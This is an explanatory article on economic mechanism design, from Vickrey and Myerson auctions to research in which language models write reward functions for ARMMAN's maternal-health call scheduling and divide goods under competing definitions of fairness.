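# Language models that propose and search over economic mechanisms

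## Auctions, allocation rules and voting as designed mechanisms

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with writing rules for people who have their own aims and know things the rule-maker does not. Examples include auctions, voting procedures and formulas for splitting the cost of a swimming pool among neighbours. Economists traditionally derived these rules by hand and proved theorems about them, and from about 2002 computer scientists also used programs to search for them. Since 2023 researchers have used large language models, which write text and code in response to ordinary-language requests, for part of this work. The standards for judging such rules are much older than the models, and a sale of one object with two potential buyers illustrates most of them.

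### One painting, two bidders

A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report into an outcome. Their true preferences are private, so the rule can use only what they choose to report. An auction mechanism has an allocation rule, which determines who receives what, and a payment rule, which determines how much each participant pays.

Suppose a seller offers a painting to Ana, who would pay at most €800 for it, and to Ben, who would pay at most €300. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid what the painting is worth to them, Ana wins, pays €300 and comes out €500 ahead. She could not do better with another bid. Any bid above €300 wins at the same price, because her own bid doesn't affect what she pays, and any bid below €300 loses a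 painting she would have been glad to buy at that price. Ben could win by bidding €900, but he would then pay €800 for something worth €300 to him.

A rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Let u(v; b, c) be the gain (the value of what she receives minus what she pays) of a bidder with true value v when she bids b and the others bid c. Strategyproofness means that u(v; v, c) ≥ u(v; b, c) for every v, b and c. Economists also use a weaker version, in which honest reporting is the best choice on average if everyone else is honest. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* that the strong version holds even when the other participants behave irrationally.

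The more familiar sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, is not strategyproof. If Ana bids her true value of 0.8, she gains nothing, while a bid just above Ben's 0.3 would have gained her almost 0.5. Her regret, the most she could gain by misreporting, is therefore 0.5. A rule is strategyproof exactly when every participant's regret is zero for every possible report. Vickrey showed that when two sensible bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids half her value in this auction, so Ana would bid 0.4.

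The second-price auction also satisfies individual rationality, which means that no participant ends up worse off than by staying out. Neither guarantee rules out collusion, and Vickrey assumed that bidders do not collude. He also worried that the seller might insert a fake bid just below the highest one, and suggested having a trustworthy third party collect the envelopes to prevent this.

Honest and voluntary participation is easy to secure if nothing else matters. Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, gives the example of neighbours who want a pool that costs 1. Each of n households is asked to pay 1/n, and the pool is built only if all of them agree. No household gains by lying or pays more than the pool is worth to it. But with ten households, one that values the pool at 0.09 will refuse to pay its 0.1 share and so stop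 the project, even if the other nine value the pool at 0.5 each. Someone therefore still has to specify what the rule should achieve, subject to the constraints of truthfulness and individual rationality.

In auctions, the usual goals are revenue, the sum of the payments, and welfare, the sum of everyone's gains. When Ana buys the painting for 0.3, she gains 0.5 and the seller gains 0.3, so welfare is 0.8. The price only moves money between them. If Ben had received the painting, welfare would have been 0.3 at any price.

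Voting is mechanism design without payments, and it belongs to social choice, the theory of choosing one outcome for a group from its members' preferences. Truthfulness is much harder to get without money. For example, a voter whose favorite candidate has no chance of winning has a reason to vote for their second choice instead. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that if a voting rule can select any of three or more outcomes and no single voter dictates the result, then some voter in some situation does better by lying. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the theorem assumes voters could have any preferences, so a rule designed for a setting where only certain preferences occur may avoid the problem.

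A designer can search only among truthful mechanisms without losing the good outcomes of rules under which people lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. Suppose participants tell their real preferences to an interface placed in front of any mechanism, and the interface submits whatever strategic report would have served them best. The outcomes stay the same, and nobody has a reason to deceive the interface.

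### Myerson's two results

In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) worked out which auction for a single item brings the seller the most money on average, given what she knows about the bidders' likely values. Researchers who work with language models use two of his results.

A single-item allocation rule can be made truthful only if it is monotone, which means that a winner who raises her bid still wins when the other bids stay fixed. Suppose a rule broke this condition and gave Ana the painting at a bid of 0.4 but not at 0.6. She pays p if she wins and q if she loses. The payment p cannot vary with her winning bid, or she would always choose the winning bid with the lowest payment. If her value is 0.4, bidding truthfully is optimal only if 0.4 − p ≥ −q. If her value is 0.6, it is optimal only if −q ≥ 0.6 − p. Together these imply 0.4 ≥ 0.6, which is false, so no payment rule can make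 this allocation rule truthful.

Under a monotone rule each bidder faces a threshold, and the winner pays exactly that: the lowest bid with which she would still have won, her critical price. Losers pay nothing. In the second-price auction Ana's critical price is Ben's bid. So the allocation rule determines the payments, and a search needs to look for only half of the auction. (Myerson stated monotonicity for a bidder's average chance of winning. The bid-by-bid form is the one that Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, use when they let a model write allocation rules and leave the payments to fixed, hand-written code.)

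The other result picks out the monotone rule that earns the most. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v, roughly how likely values close to v are. The bidder's virtual value is

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

If a shop with one customer lowers its price slightly from v, it raises its chance of a sale in proportion to f(v), and each extra sale brings in about v. But it also loses the amount of the price cut if the customer would have paid the old price, which happens with probability 1 − F(v). The virtual value is the net gain per extra sale. Where it is negative, the shop does better with a higher price.

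Myerson proved that, if the item is worth nothing to the seller and a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. Revenue is therefore highest when the seller sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps the item if that virtual value is negative. This rule is monotone whenever virtual values rise with true values. For other distributions, Myerson first flattens the virtual values over the stretches where they fall.

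If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, and the virtual value is 2v − 1. It reaches zero at 0.5, which becomes the reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. Ana's bid of 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6 and Ben's bid of 0.3 has a virtual value of −0.4, so Ana wins. She would have won with any bid down to 0.5, so she pays 0.5 instead of the 0.3 she paid in the plain second-price auction. If Ben had bid 0.6, she would have paid 0.6. If the bids had been 0.4 and 0.3, nobody would have got the painting, even though both bidders valued it more than the seller did.

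With two such bidders, the reserve price raises average revenue by 1/12, from 1/3 to 5/12. It lowers average welfare by the same amount, from 2/3 to 7/12, because one time in four both values fall below 0.5 and the painting goes unsold. Which auction is better depends on whether the goal is revenue or welfare.

The optimal auction can also deny the item to the bidder who values it most. Suppose Ben's value could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, while Ana's range stays at 0 to 1. His virtual value is then 2v − 2. If Ana values the painting at 0.8 and Ben at 1.2, her virtual value is 0.6 and his is 0.4, so she wins and pays 0.7. Myerson acknowledges that such an auction discriminates against bidders whose values might be high, which discourages those bidders from bidding low. He also warns that if the seller has the distributions wrong, the auction stays truthful and individually rational but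 may no longer earn the most.

### Finding mechanisms by computation

The formula covers only one item. Decades later, economists still had no complete solution for two bidders and two items. This is a large part of why people turned to automated mechanism design, which means finding a mechanism for a given setting by computation instead of deriving it by hand.

Conitzer and Sandholm framed mechanism design as an optimisation problem in 2002. The designer lists the types (possible preferences) each participant might have, their probabilities, the possible outcomes and a goal such as expected welfare. The unknowns are the probabilities with which the mechanism selects each outcome after each combination of reports. Truthfulness is expressed as a set of inequalities, one for each combination of a participant's true type, a possible lie and the others' reports. These inequalities are linear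 in the unknowns, so linear programming, a standard method, finds the best mechanism. Allowing the mechanism to choose outcomes at random makes the problem tractable. If it must name a single outcome each time, the problem becomes NP-complete even with two participants, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

The linear program scales poorly because its table of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of participants, and continuous values have to be grouped into a few bins. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) ran it for two bidders and three items with five bins per value. It had about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. The resulting auction sometimes charged bidders more than the items were worth to them when their values fell between the bins. Liu and colleagues also complain that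 the output may be a giant table of numbers that gives a reader little idea of why the auction works.

Other researchers did not try to cover every possible rule. In the early 2000s, Steve Phelps and colleagues evolved the pricing rule of a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both make offers. They used genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the highest-scoring programs in a population. Niu and Parsons (2018) explain in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* that such empirical methods are appealing because theorists often have to simplify an auction so much to prove anything about it that the result is hard to apply to a real market. Wang used a similar method for a market in undisclosed software vulnerabilities. He chose a known family of auctions, described its members by the coefficients of a Fourier series (a sum of waves), and adjusted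 the coefficients with an evolutionary search. In both cases a person chose the class of rules beforehand, and the search could not find rules outside it. Liu and colleagues call design within such hand-specified families only partly automated, since specifying a good family still takes human insight.

Neural networks removed much of that restriction. RegretNet, built by Dütting and colleagues, has two networks that each take in all the bids. One outputs the probability that each bidder receives each item. The other outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of the value she reported for what she gets, so an honest bidder never pays more than it is worth to her. This design does not guarantee that bidders will be truthful, so the networks are trained to discourage lying. For every sampled set of values, training first searches for each bidder's most profitable lie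 by adjusting her bid in 25 steps, each in the direction that raises her gain. It then changes the networks to raise revenue and reduce the gain from those lies, which is called regret. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that the designer chooses the settings for the penalty on regret, which control the trade-off between revenue and honesty.

For one bidder and two items, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.554 on average, compared with the proven optimum of 0.550 for a truthful auction. It exceeded that optimum because the learned auction is slightly untruthful, with an average regret below 0.001. For two bidders and two items, where nobody knew the optimum, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction in two truthful families. That gap is harder to attribute to regret, which added only about 0.004 in the one-bidder case. The three-item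 problem took about nine hours, and auctions with five bidders and ten items took under thirteen.

Two drawbacks remained. The first is that regret was small but not zero, and *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) stresses that it can only be measured empirically, by searching for lies that would profit a bidder. Dütting and colleagues searched from 1,000 random starting points, but even a search that thorough can miss some. The second is that the rule is stored in a network's weights, where neither a bidder nor a regulator can read it. Liu and colleagues turn to language models for this reason, because economists write mechanisms as formulas and a language model can write formulas as code.

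### Where a language model comes in

According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey that Novikov compiled with the help of language models, learning AI systems began to design mechanisms and participate in them in 2023. A language model can take three roles in designing a mechanism.

Given a written description of a situation and a goal, a language model can draft an allocation rule, and perhaps a payment rule. It draws on what it learned about auctions in training, and it has to fill in any details the description leaves out.

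A language model can propose variants of a rule in a search, as it does in the work of Liu and colleagues. A program scores each candidate rule, and the model only suggests which ones to try next. The scoring program defines the goal, so the people who write it decide what counts as better.

A language model can also perform a step within the decision procedure itself. In what researchers call generative social choice, a group decides from opinions in free text, with no fixed list of options to rank. The model writes candidate statements or estimates how far each member would agree with them. Any guarantee about the outcome then holds only to the extent that the model does its step correctly.

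## Turning a goal stated in words into an objective in code

A program can search for a good allocation rule only after someone has written the goal as a formula. For an auction this is easy, because revenue and welfare are already sums of money. Charities and public bodies tend to state their goals in words, such as "prioritise older mothers". A language model can turn these into a line of code.

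A language model can alter a stated goal in three ways when turning it into code. It can interpret a vague word, for instance by deciding that "older" means over 40. It can fill in a missing weight, such as how much more an older mother counts than a younger one. It can also replace the goal with something easier to compute, for example by rewarding illiteracy when the instruction was about women who are hard to reach by phone. Someone has to make the first two choices because code needs exact cut-offs and weights, but replacing the goal is unnecessary. A rule can score well on the replacement and still miss what the person wanted.

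### Whom to call this week

The main case comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22% of them drop out within three months. Health workers call women to keep them listening, but can reach only a small share each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe the program that was first used to select whom to call in April 2022 and has since served more than 350,000 mothers.

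The program treats the choice of which mothers to call as a restless multi-armed bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler with a limited number of coins has to choose which slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. The problem is restless if the machines change even while nobody plays them. Here each mother is a machine and each live call is a coin. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The program uses her registration details and past listening patterns to estimate how likely she is to be engaged next week with a call and without one. The weekly reward is 1 for each engaged mother and 0 for each of the others.

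Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers is intractable, so the program uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. Each mother's index is the smallest bonus that, if added to the planner's reward for not calling her, would make calling and not calling equally good. A high index means that a call would do a lot of good, so health workers call the mothers with the highest indices. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, this method prevented 32% of the drop in engagement that occurred without calls. Calling mothers in rotation prevented 5%, which was not statistically significant.

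The system's designers wanted healthier mothers and babies, but before any language model was involved, they had already chosen to reward half a minute of listening instead, because the phone company's records show it. A later survey of 1,554 respondents partly supports this substitution. Mothers whom the program had selected and health workers had called scored 0.31 on a question about still taking calcium pills, against 0.24 for similar mothers who got no call. The difference for iron pills was smaller (0.28 against 0.23) and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

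Changing the reward can change who gets the call. Over a single week, a call's value is the reward for an engaged week times the increase in the chance of engagement. Suppose a call would raise that chance from 0.3 to 0.6 for Asha, who is 25, and from 0.5 to 0.6 for Meena, who is 52. If the reward is 1 for everybody, a call is worth 0.3 for Asha and 0.1 for Meena, so Asha gets it. If the reward is 2.1 for the oldest mothers and 0.1 for the rest, a call is worth 0.03 for Asha and 0.21 for Meena, so Meena gets it instead.

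### The Decision-Language Model

In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), Behari, Zhang and colleagues built a system that rewrites this reward when a planner types a sentence. They tested it with Google's Gemini Pro, in English, and only in simulation. Each run used a sample of 48 mothers from anonymised 2022 records of 7,668. The simulation took each mother's income and schooling from these records, which assumes that nobody would misstate them to get more calls.

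One instruction was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The system sends Gemini this sentence with a numbered list of yes-or-no features (such as age band, language, schooling, phone owner, preferred calling time and income) and directions for writing a one-line reward function in Python. Gemini proposes two candidates. In a published run, one candidate gave a bonus to every mother over 30 and the other only to those over 40.

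For each candidate, the system trains a neural network to allocate calls to maximise that reward. It then simulates the allocation and tabulates which groups the engaged weeks came from. The oldest band, 51 to 60, accounted for 28.2% of them under the broader bonus and 31.7% under the narrower one. Gemini receives both tables along with the original sentence and picks the function that fits better, in this case the narrower one. The system adds the chosen function to the prompt for another round of proposals. Behari and colleagues call the picking step reflection, and they use it because nobody has a numerical measure of success for a sentence that a planner has just typed. The model therefore writes the objective and also judges whether it matches the instruction.

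The researchers tested the system on sixteen instructions, writing for each a reward formula that the system never saw. A score of 0 means the allocation does no better than random calls, and 1 means it does as well as one trained directly on the human formula. The system averaged 0.93 with reflection and 0.87 without it (0.92 and 0.85 when averaged task by task). ARMMAN's existing reward, which counts every mother equally, averaged 0.57. Reflection brought a statistically significant gain in eight of the sixteen tasks, but did some harm where the first attempt was already right. For an instruction to favour both the youngest and the oldest, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.92. Asking Gemini to reason step by step made no significant difference.

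These scores measure agreement with one reading of the instructions. All sixteen specify only a slight preference, without giving a weight, so the researchers and the model each chose their own. In every human formula, an engaged week counts 2.1 for the favoured group and 0.1 for everyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One function that the system produced for the oldest mothers used 1.2 and 1, which most English speakers would probably find closer to "slightly". Under that function, a call is worth 0.12 for Meena and 0.3 for Asha, so Asha gets the call that the human formula would have given to Meena.

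The average score for that task was still 0.99, so either such differences in weight matter little in the simulation or most runs landed closer to the human numbers. The sample prompt that Behari and colleagues published would have helped runs match those numbers. Its worked example, about older and richer mothers, uses the weights 0.1 and 2, as all sixteen human formulas do. A planner with a different idea of "slightly" would need to change the numbers in the example.

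The human-written formulas also substitute one measure for another. One instruction asks for priority to "impoverished younger mothers" and tells the model to work from age and education. The matching formula rewards illiteracy as a stand-in for poverty, although the data include seven income brackets.

### An instruction that the model could not pin down

In the hardest task, the model had to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" and favour the women at risk because of them. The researchers meant women whose husband or family owns the phone, but Gemini's functions included illiteracy, evening calling times and registration with a particular organisation. In one published run, Gemini chose a function that rewarded youth and language more than phone access, with bonuses of 5 for mothers aged 10 to 20, 4 for those aged 21 to 30, 3 for speakers of Gujarati and 2 for women who use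 a family member's phone.

Reflection could not correct this because the alternative candidate produced almost the same allocation. No group's share of the engaged weeks differed by more than about one percentage point between the two tables. Behari and colleagues conclude that a person may have to step in when an instruction is this ambiguous, and they expect health experts to monitor the tables in any real deployment.

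The scores did not reveal the problem. With reflection, only 6% of the features in the functions for this task matched those in the human formula, but the task scored 0.92. Even when the instruction was clear, to favour women who do not own their own phone, the functions included on average only 17% of the relevant features and scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may find other features that correlate with the right ones. A score computed on 48 mothers at a time may also be too coarse to distinguish a good translation from a lucky one. If the correlated features do work, they work only as long as the correlation holds, and a planner who moves the programme to another region has no reason to expect that it will.

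The paper also proves that a transformer, the type of network behind Gemini, could find good weights by trying values on a grid. The proof assumes that the model has already identified the relevant features and that its rating of an allocation always improves as the weights approach the true ones. It shows only that some transformer could do this, not that Gemini does. The assumption about features clearly failed for "technical challenges".

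### Who settles a conflict between two goals

An instruction often contains more than one goal. If a planner asks for priority to older mothers and to mothers with low incomes, each call may help one group at the expense of the other. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, object that the Decision-Language Model resolves this conflict in a way nobody can see. Gemini picks a function after reading the tables, and how it balances the groups depends on whatever leanings it has about fairness. In their tests, it sometimes strongly favoured one group, and at other times it picked a function when another candidate was better for both.

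Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model. Gemini still writes the candidates, four in each of five rounds, but a separate component, the adjudicator, scores each candidate on every goal in the instruction. The adjudicator then combines the scores with a social welfare function, a formula that turns the benefits to several groups into one number. The user selects the formula, which can be the sum, the product or the minimum of the scores.

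Suppose reward function A scores 0.9 for older mothers and 0.1 for mothers with low incomes, while B scores 0.5 and 0.4.

| Formula | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.20 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |

The sum accepts a near-total loss for one group if the other gains enough. The minimum looks only at the group that does worse, and the product lies in between. All three belong to one family, the generalised means

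f(s₁, …, sₗ) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₗᵖ) / l)^(1/p),

where l is the number of goals. Setting p to 1 gives the average, which ranks candidates as the sum does. As p approaches 0 the formula ranks them by their product, and as p goes to minus infinity it ranks them by their minimum. In the example, the winner changes from A to B when p drops to somewhere between 0.75 and 0.7.

A user who prefers the sum can also give the goals different weights. A wins as long as the goal about older mothers has more than three sevenths of the total weight. The units of the scores also act as weights. Doubling all the scores for low income would make B win under the sum by 1.3 to 1.1. The product would still rank the two functions as before, because doubling one factor doubles both products. Verma and colleagues put the goals on a common scale by measuring each score as a change relative to ARMMAN's existing reward.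 Such a change can be negative, but the family of means is defined only for positive scores. Under the product, two losses multiply to a positive number and look like a gain.

The adjudicator can get its scores in two ways. In the first, which takes more computation, Gemini writes a separate reward function for each goal, such as "older mothers". The system then simulates the calls that a candidate would lead to and adds up the reward they earn under that goal's function. In the second, Gemini rates each candidate's fit with each goal from 1 to 5.

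### How the adjudicator compares with the model's own choice

Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for twelve weeks, again with Gemini Pro. They used ARMMAN's records for the mothers' features and their behaviour without calls, but generated the effects of calls artificially because real calls were too rare to give reliable estimates. Twelve instructions each named two groups, such as mothers with low incomes and mothers with high education. The researchers took "low" and "high" to mean the lowest and highest bands in the data, and measured how much each group's engagement changed from its level under the existing reward.

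| How the reward function was chosen | Sum of the two changes | Smaller of the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's first draft | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Gemini picks (Decision-Language Model) | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Gemini picks, with examples of how to choose | 4.3% | −5.0% |
| Simulated scores, sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Simulated scores, product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulated scores, minimum | 11.5% | 2.1% |
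| Gemini's ratings, sum | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Gemini's ratings, product | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Gemini's ratings, minimum | 8.2% | −1.6% |

The planner had asked to favour two groups. When Gemini picked the function itself, the worse-served group typically ended up with less engagement than before. With simulated scores, both groups usually gained. Giving Gemini examples of how to choose did not close the gap. Verma and colleagues write that the adjudicator also beats all the model-only methods when it uses Gemini's ratings, but their figures for the ARMMAN data contradict this. With the product, it did worse than the Decision-Language Model on both measures, and with the sum it did worse for the less-favoured group. Most of the improvement seems to come from simulating the consequences for each goal separately, and an outside formula does not help much if the scores it combines are poor.

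The researchers also prove a bound on the welfare lost to noisy scores. If every score is within a factor α of the truth, the chosen function loses at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best available welfare, or 19% when α = 0.9. The bound covers only errors in measuring a goal, so it doesn't help if the goal is defined wrongly.

The model still chooses the definitions. In the synthetic version of the experiment, the prompt explicitly lets Gemini decide whether "low" means the lowest band or the lowest three. That choice can determine whether the planner's instruction was carried out. When Verma and colleagues recalculated their ARMMAN results with the three lowest or highest bands as the favoured groups, the sum of the two changes was negative under every method, from −0.4% for simulated scores with the minimum to about −10% for Gemini's first draft. A planner who had meant the three lowest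 income brackets would therefore have seen those mothers lose out. The ranking of the methods stayed similar.

A single-goal function can also encode a different goal from the one stated, and the adjudicator will then reward candidates for serving the wrong goal. In a sample exchange in the paper, the instruction is to focus on young mothers, but Gemini's reply rewards feature 7. In the list that accompanies the prompt, feature 7 stands for having completed sixth to ninth grade. A planner who read the code without checking that list would not notice the mismatch. Feature 7 stood for the youngest age band in the earlier list of Behari and colleagues, so the reply may be left over from older code.

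Favouring one group can also harm people not mentioned in the instruction. In one example, priority for low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated ones. Across the instructions with one or two goals, the functions Gemini picked lowered total engagement by 6.2%. Verma and colleagues therefore let the user add goals such as "do not change the distribution by education". The adjudicator scores such a goal by how much engagement would have to move between groups to restore the original distribution.

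Adding the same request to the Decision-Language Model's prompt reduced the unintended shift only from 0.30 to 0.28, and the favoured groups' gain fell from 6.8% to −0.3%. With the adjudicator, the shift fell from 0.32 to 0.10, and the favoured groups gained 15.4%, compared with 13.1% before. Perhaps the study's most practical result for users is that a side condition took effect when it had its own score but had almost no effect as an extra sentence in the prompt.

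### Training a small model to write the reward

Both systems send prompts to a large commercial model and run many simulations for every new instruction. Non-profits with sensitive data may not be able to use an outside provider, and the Decision-Language Model slows down as the number of mothers grows. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead trains Phi-3 Mini, a small model that an organisation can run on its own machines, to write a good reward function on the first attempt.

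The researchers needed examples of better and worse functions, but human judgements were too expensive. They instead had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, write 20 candidate functions for each of 190 instructions. After simulating the resulting allocations, they had it compare 50 pairs per instruction, ten times each. The training method allows for noise in these judgements. If the judge preferred the first function with frequency q, training treats the true preference as lying within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ sets the degree of caution, and uses the end of that range least favourable to the current prediction of the model being trained. That model therefore learns to be confident only where the judge was consistent. With ρ = 0.1, a 5–5 split gives a range from 0.34 to 0.66, while a 9–1 split gives a range from about 0.81 to 0.99.

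Without added noise, the best cautious version earned 5,797 points under Behari and colleagues' human-written formulas, compared with 5,465 for ordinary training on the same pairs and 6,073 for the Decision-Language Model with the newer Gemini 2.0. GPT-4o mini also compared each method's allocations with those from a reward function it had chosen earlier. The Decision-Language Model won 25% of these comparisons, and the trained versions won between 12% and 18%.

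In the published examples, the model sometimes interprets the stated goal and sometimes replaces it. For "midday calls", the model with ordinary training favoured the slot from 10:30 to 12:30 over the one from 12:30 to 3, while the cautious one used only the later slot. Asked to prefer young and elderly mothers, the ordinary version added bonuses for little schooling and low income. The cautious version dropped the income bonus but kept one for schooling, which the instruction had not mentioned. Kim and colleagues explain that little schooling or a low income can be indirect signs of youth, but the data record age directly, so no stand-in was needed. Caution about noise can remove a stand-in on which the judge's verdicts vary, but it does little about one the judge consistently favours, because the method gives the most weight to consistent judgements.

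(As printed, these formulas pay the bonus whether or not the mother is engaged. Taken literally, that would leave the calls unchanged, since a payment that arrives either way adds nothing to the value of a call. The authors presumably shortened the code.)

ARMMAN has not yet used any of this to decide which mothers to call. In their 2026 review of the live service, Verma and colleagues mention steering with a language model only as a line of research. The reward they describe is still one point for each mother who listens.

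## What a model assumes when "fair" is left undefined

The planners in the ARMMAN studies said which mothers they wanted to favour. A planner who asks only for a "fair" allocation specifies less, because economists define fairness in several ways, and a division can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. A few experiments in which language models divide goods, or judge a division, give some idea of which definition a model uses by default.

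### Four fair ways to split an inheritance

Suppose Ana and Ben inherit a clock, a rug and a lamp, and each divides 100 points among them to show how much they want each. Ana gives the clock 45, the rug 20 and the lamp 35, and Ben gives them 35, 40 and 25. They can also give an item to someone else. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, chose these numbers so that no division satisfies more than one of four common definitions of fairness.

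| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Definition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Clock | 35 | 35 | Equal benefit |
| Clock | Rug | 45 | 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Clock | Rug and lamp | 45 | 65 | Helping the worst-off |
| Clock and lamp | Rug | 80 | 40 | Largest total benefit |

Equal benefit, or equitability, means that everyone's share is worth the same to them, or as nearly the same as possible. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. The first row is not envy-free, because Ana would still rather have Ben's clock. The second row is envy-free only because neither of them gets the lamp. If Ben had it too, Ana would value his share at 55 and her own at 45. If Ana had it, Ben would value her share at 60 and his own at 40.

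The third row makes the worse-off person as well off as possible, a principle economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. The fourth gives each item to whoever values it most, which leaves Ben with half of what Ana gets.

The equal division in the first row leaves both heirs worse off than the second row does. Taken literally, even throwing everything away would satisfy the definition, because both heirs would then have a benefit of zero.

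A user of the Social Choice Language Model who selects the sum or the minimum is choosing one of the last two definitions. A formula that combines only the two benefits cannot detect envy, because envy depends on how much Ana values Ben's share.

### How four models divided the goods

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten small division problems to four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The problems and the human answers came from a questionnaire that the economists Herreiner and Puppe published in 2007. Each problem has two or three people and three to six items, and three of the problems also include money. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfied each definition, and one answer can satisfy several.

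| Who divided | Equal benefit | Envy-free | Best for the worst-off | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

People proposed equal divisions at least 3.5 times as often as any model did, and every model maximised the total more often than people did. The columns are not directly comparable because a problem usually has many envy-free divisions (28 in one case) but only one that equalises benefits.

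It isn't obvious that a model should copy the human answers. In one problem, three people can each get a benefit of 45, or they can get 48, 60 and 52 with no envy. Of the human subjects, 32.6% chose the equal division, although the other one makes everybody better off. GPT-4o chose the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed 48, 60 and 52, which many people would defend as fairer. In 69% of its attempts, Llama gave the three people 48, 20 and 97, which has the largest possible total but is harder to defend.

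Money makes equality easier to reach, but someone still has to decide which kind of fairness to use it for. In another problem, three people can take one item each, which gives them benefits of 45, 40 and 45 and leaves 5 units of money to hand out. If the second person gets the money, all three have 45, but the third still envies the first, whose item she values at 50. If the third person gets it, the benefits are 45, 40 and 50, and nobody envies anybody. Of the human subjects, 55% chose the equal division and 13% chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o found the equal division in 8% of its attempts and never found the envy-free one. Gemini found the equal division in 2% of its attempts and the envy-free one in 4%. Claude and Llama found neither.

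The models also made simpler mistakes. Suppose two people both value one item at 60 and another at 40, and have 50 units of money to share. Whoever gets the worse item should receive 35 and the other person 15, so that each ends up with 75. All the models except GPT-4o split the money equally, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65.

A possible reason, based on the models' explanations, is that the models hand out items one at a time to people who value them highly, according to Hosseini and Khanna. This often produces a large total benefit, and sometimes an envy-free division, but equalising benefits requires comparing whole divisions.

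### Menus, named criteria and roles

To test whether the models were merely bad at finding equal divisions, Hosseini and Khanna gave them menus of four or five ready-made divisions for five problems. GPT-4o now chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2% of the time. When the menu for one problem had only unequal divisions, GPT-4o picked the least unequal in 89 of 100 attempts, while Gemini picked the most unequal, with benefits of 92, 45 and 20, in 93. So the low scores for equality seem to reflect difficulty with the search in GPT-4o and Claude, and something closer to a preference in Gemini and Llama.

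Naming the criterion in the prompt helped much less than one might expect. The percentages below show how often the answer satisfied the criterion that the prompt set as the goal, averaged over four problems.

| Criterion named | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit | 17 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Envy-freeness | 34 | 28 | 15 | 6 |
| Helping the worst-off | 48 | 62 | 27 | 12 |
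| Largest total | 48 | 95 | 71 | 63 |

The division with the largest total is the easiest of the four to compute, because one can assign each item separately. It was also the models' default. In the three problems with only one such division, every model returned it most often when asked for the "most desirable" allocation or simply for "an allocation". The word "fair" therefore changed the models' answers, but rarely made them match the human ones.

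The researchers also tried telling a model that it cares about a criterion instead of giving it that criterion as a goal. They report little difference, but the share of Claude's answers that did the most for the worst-off fell from 62% to 31%.

*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tests a related question, whether a model follows an instruction about which moral principle to apply. It uses trolley problems and similar dilemmas, in which saving several people means harming someone else, and does not cover the allocation of goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published a later version in 2026, and the economist Alvin Roth (2026) reproduces its abstract in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian", choosing the best total outcome, and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds (by duties and prohibitions). OpenAI's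 o3-mini followed that instruction but would not balance the two principles when asked to. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo also leaned strongly towards the best total outcome and responded little to instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded the most.

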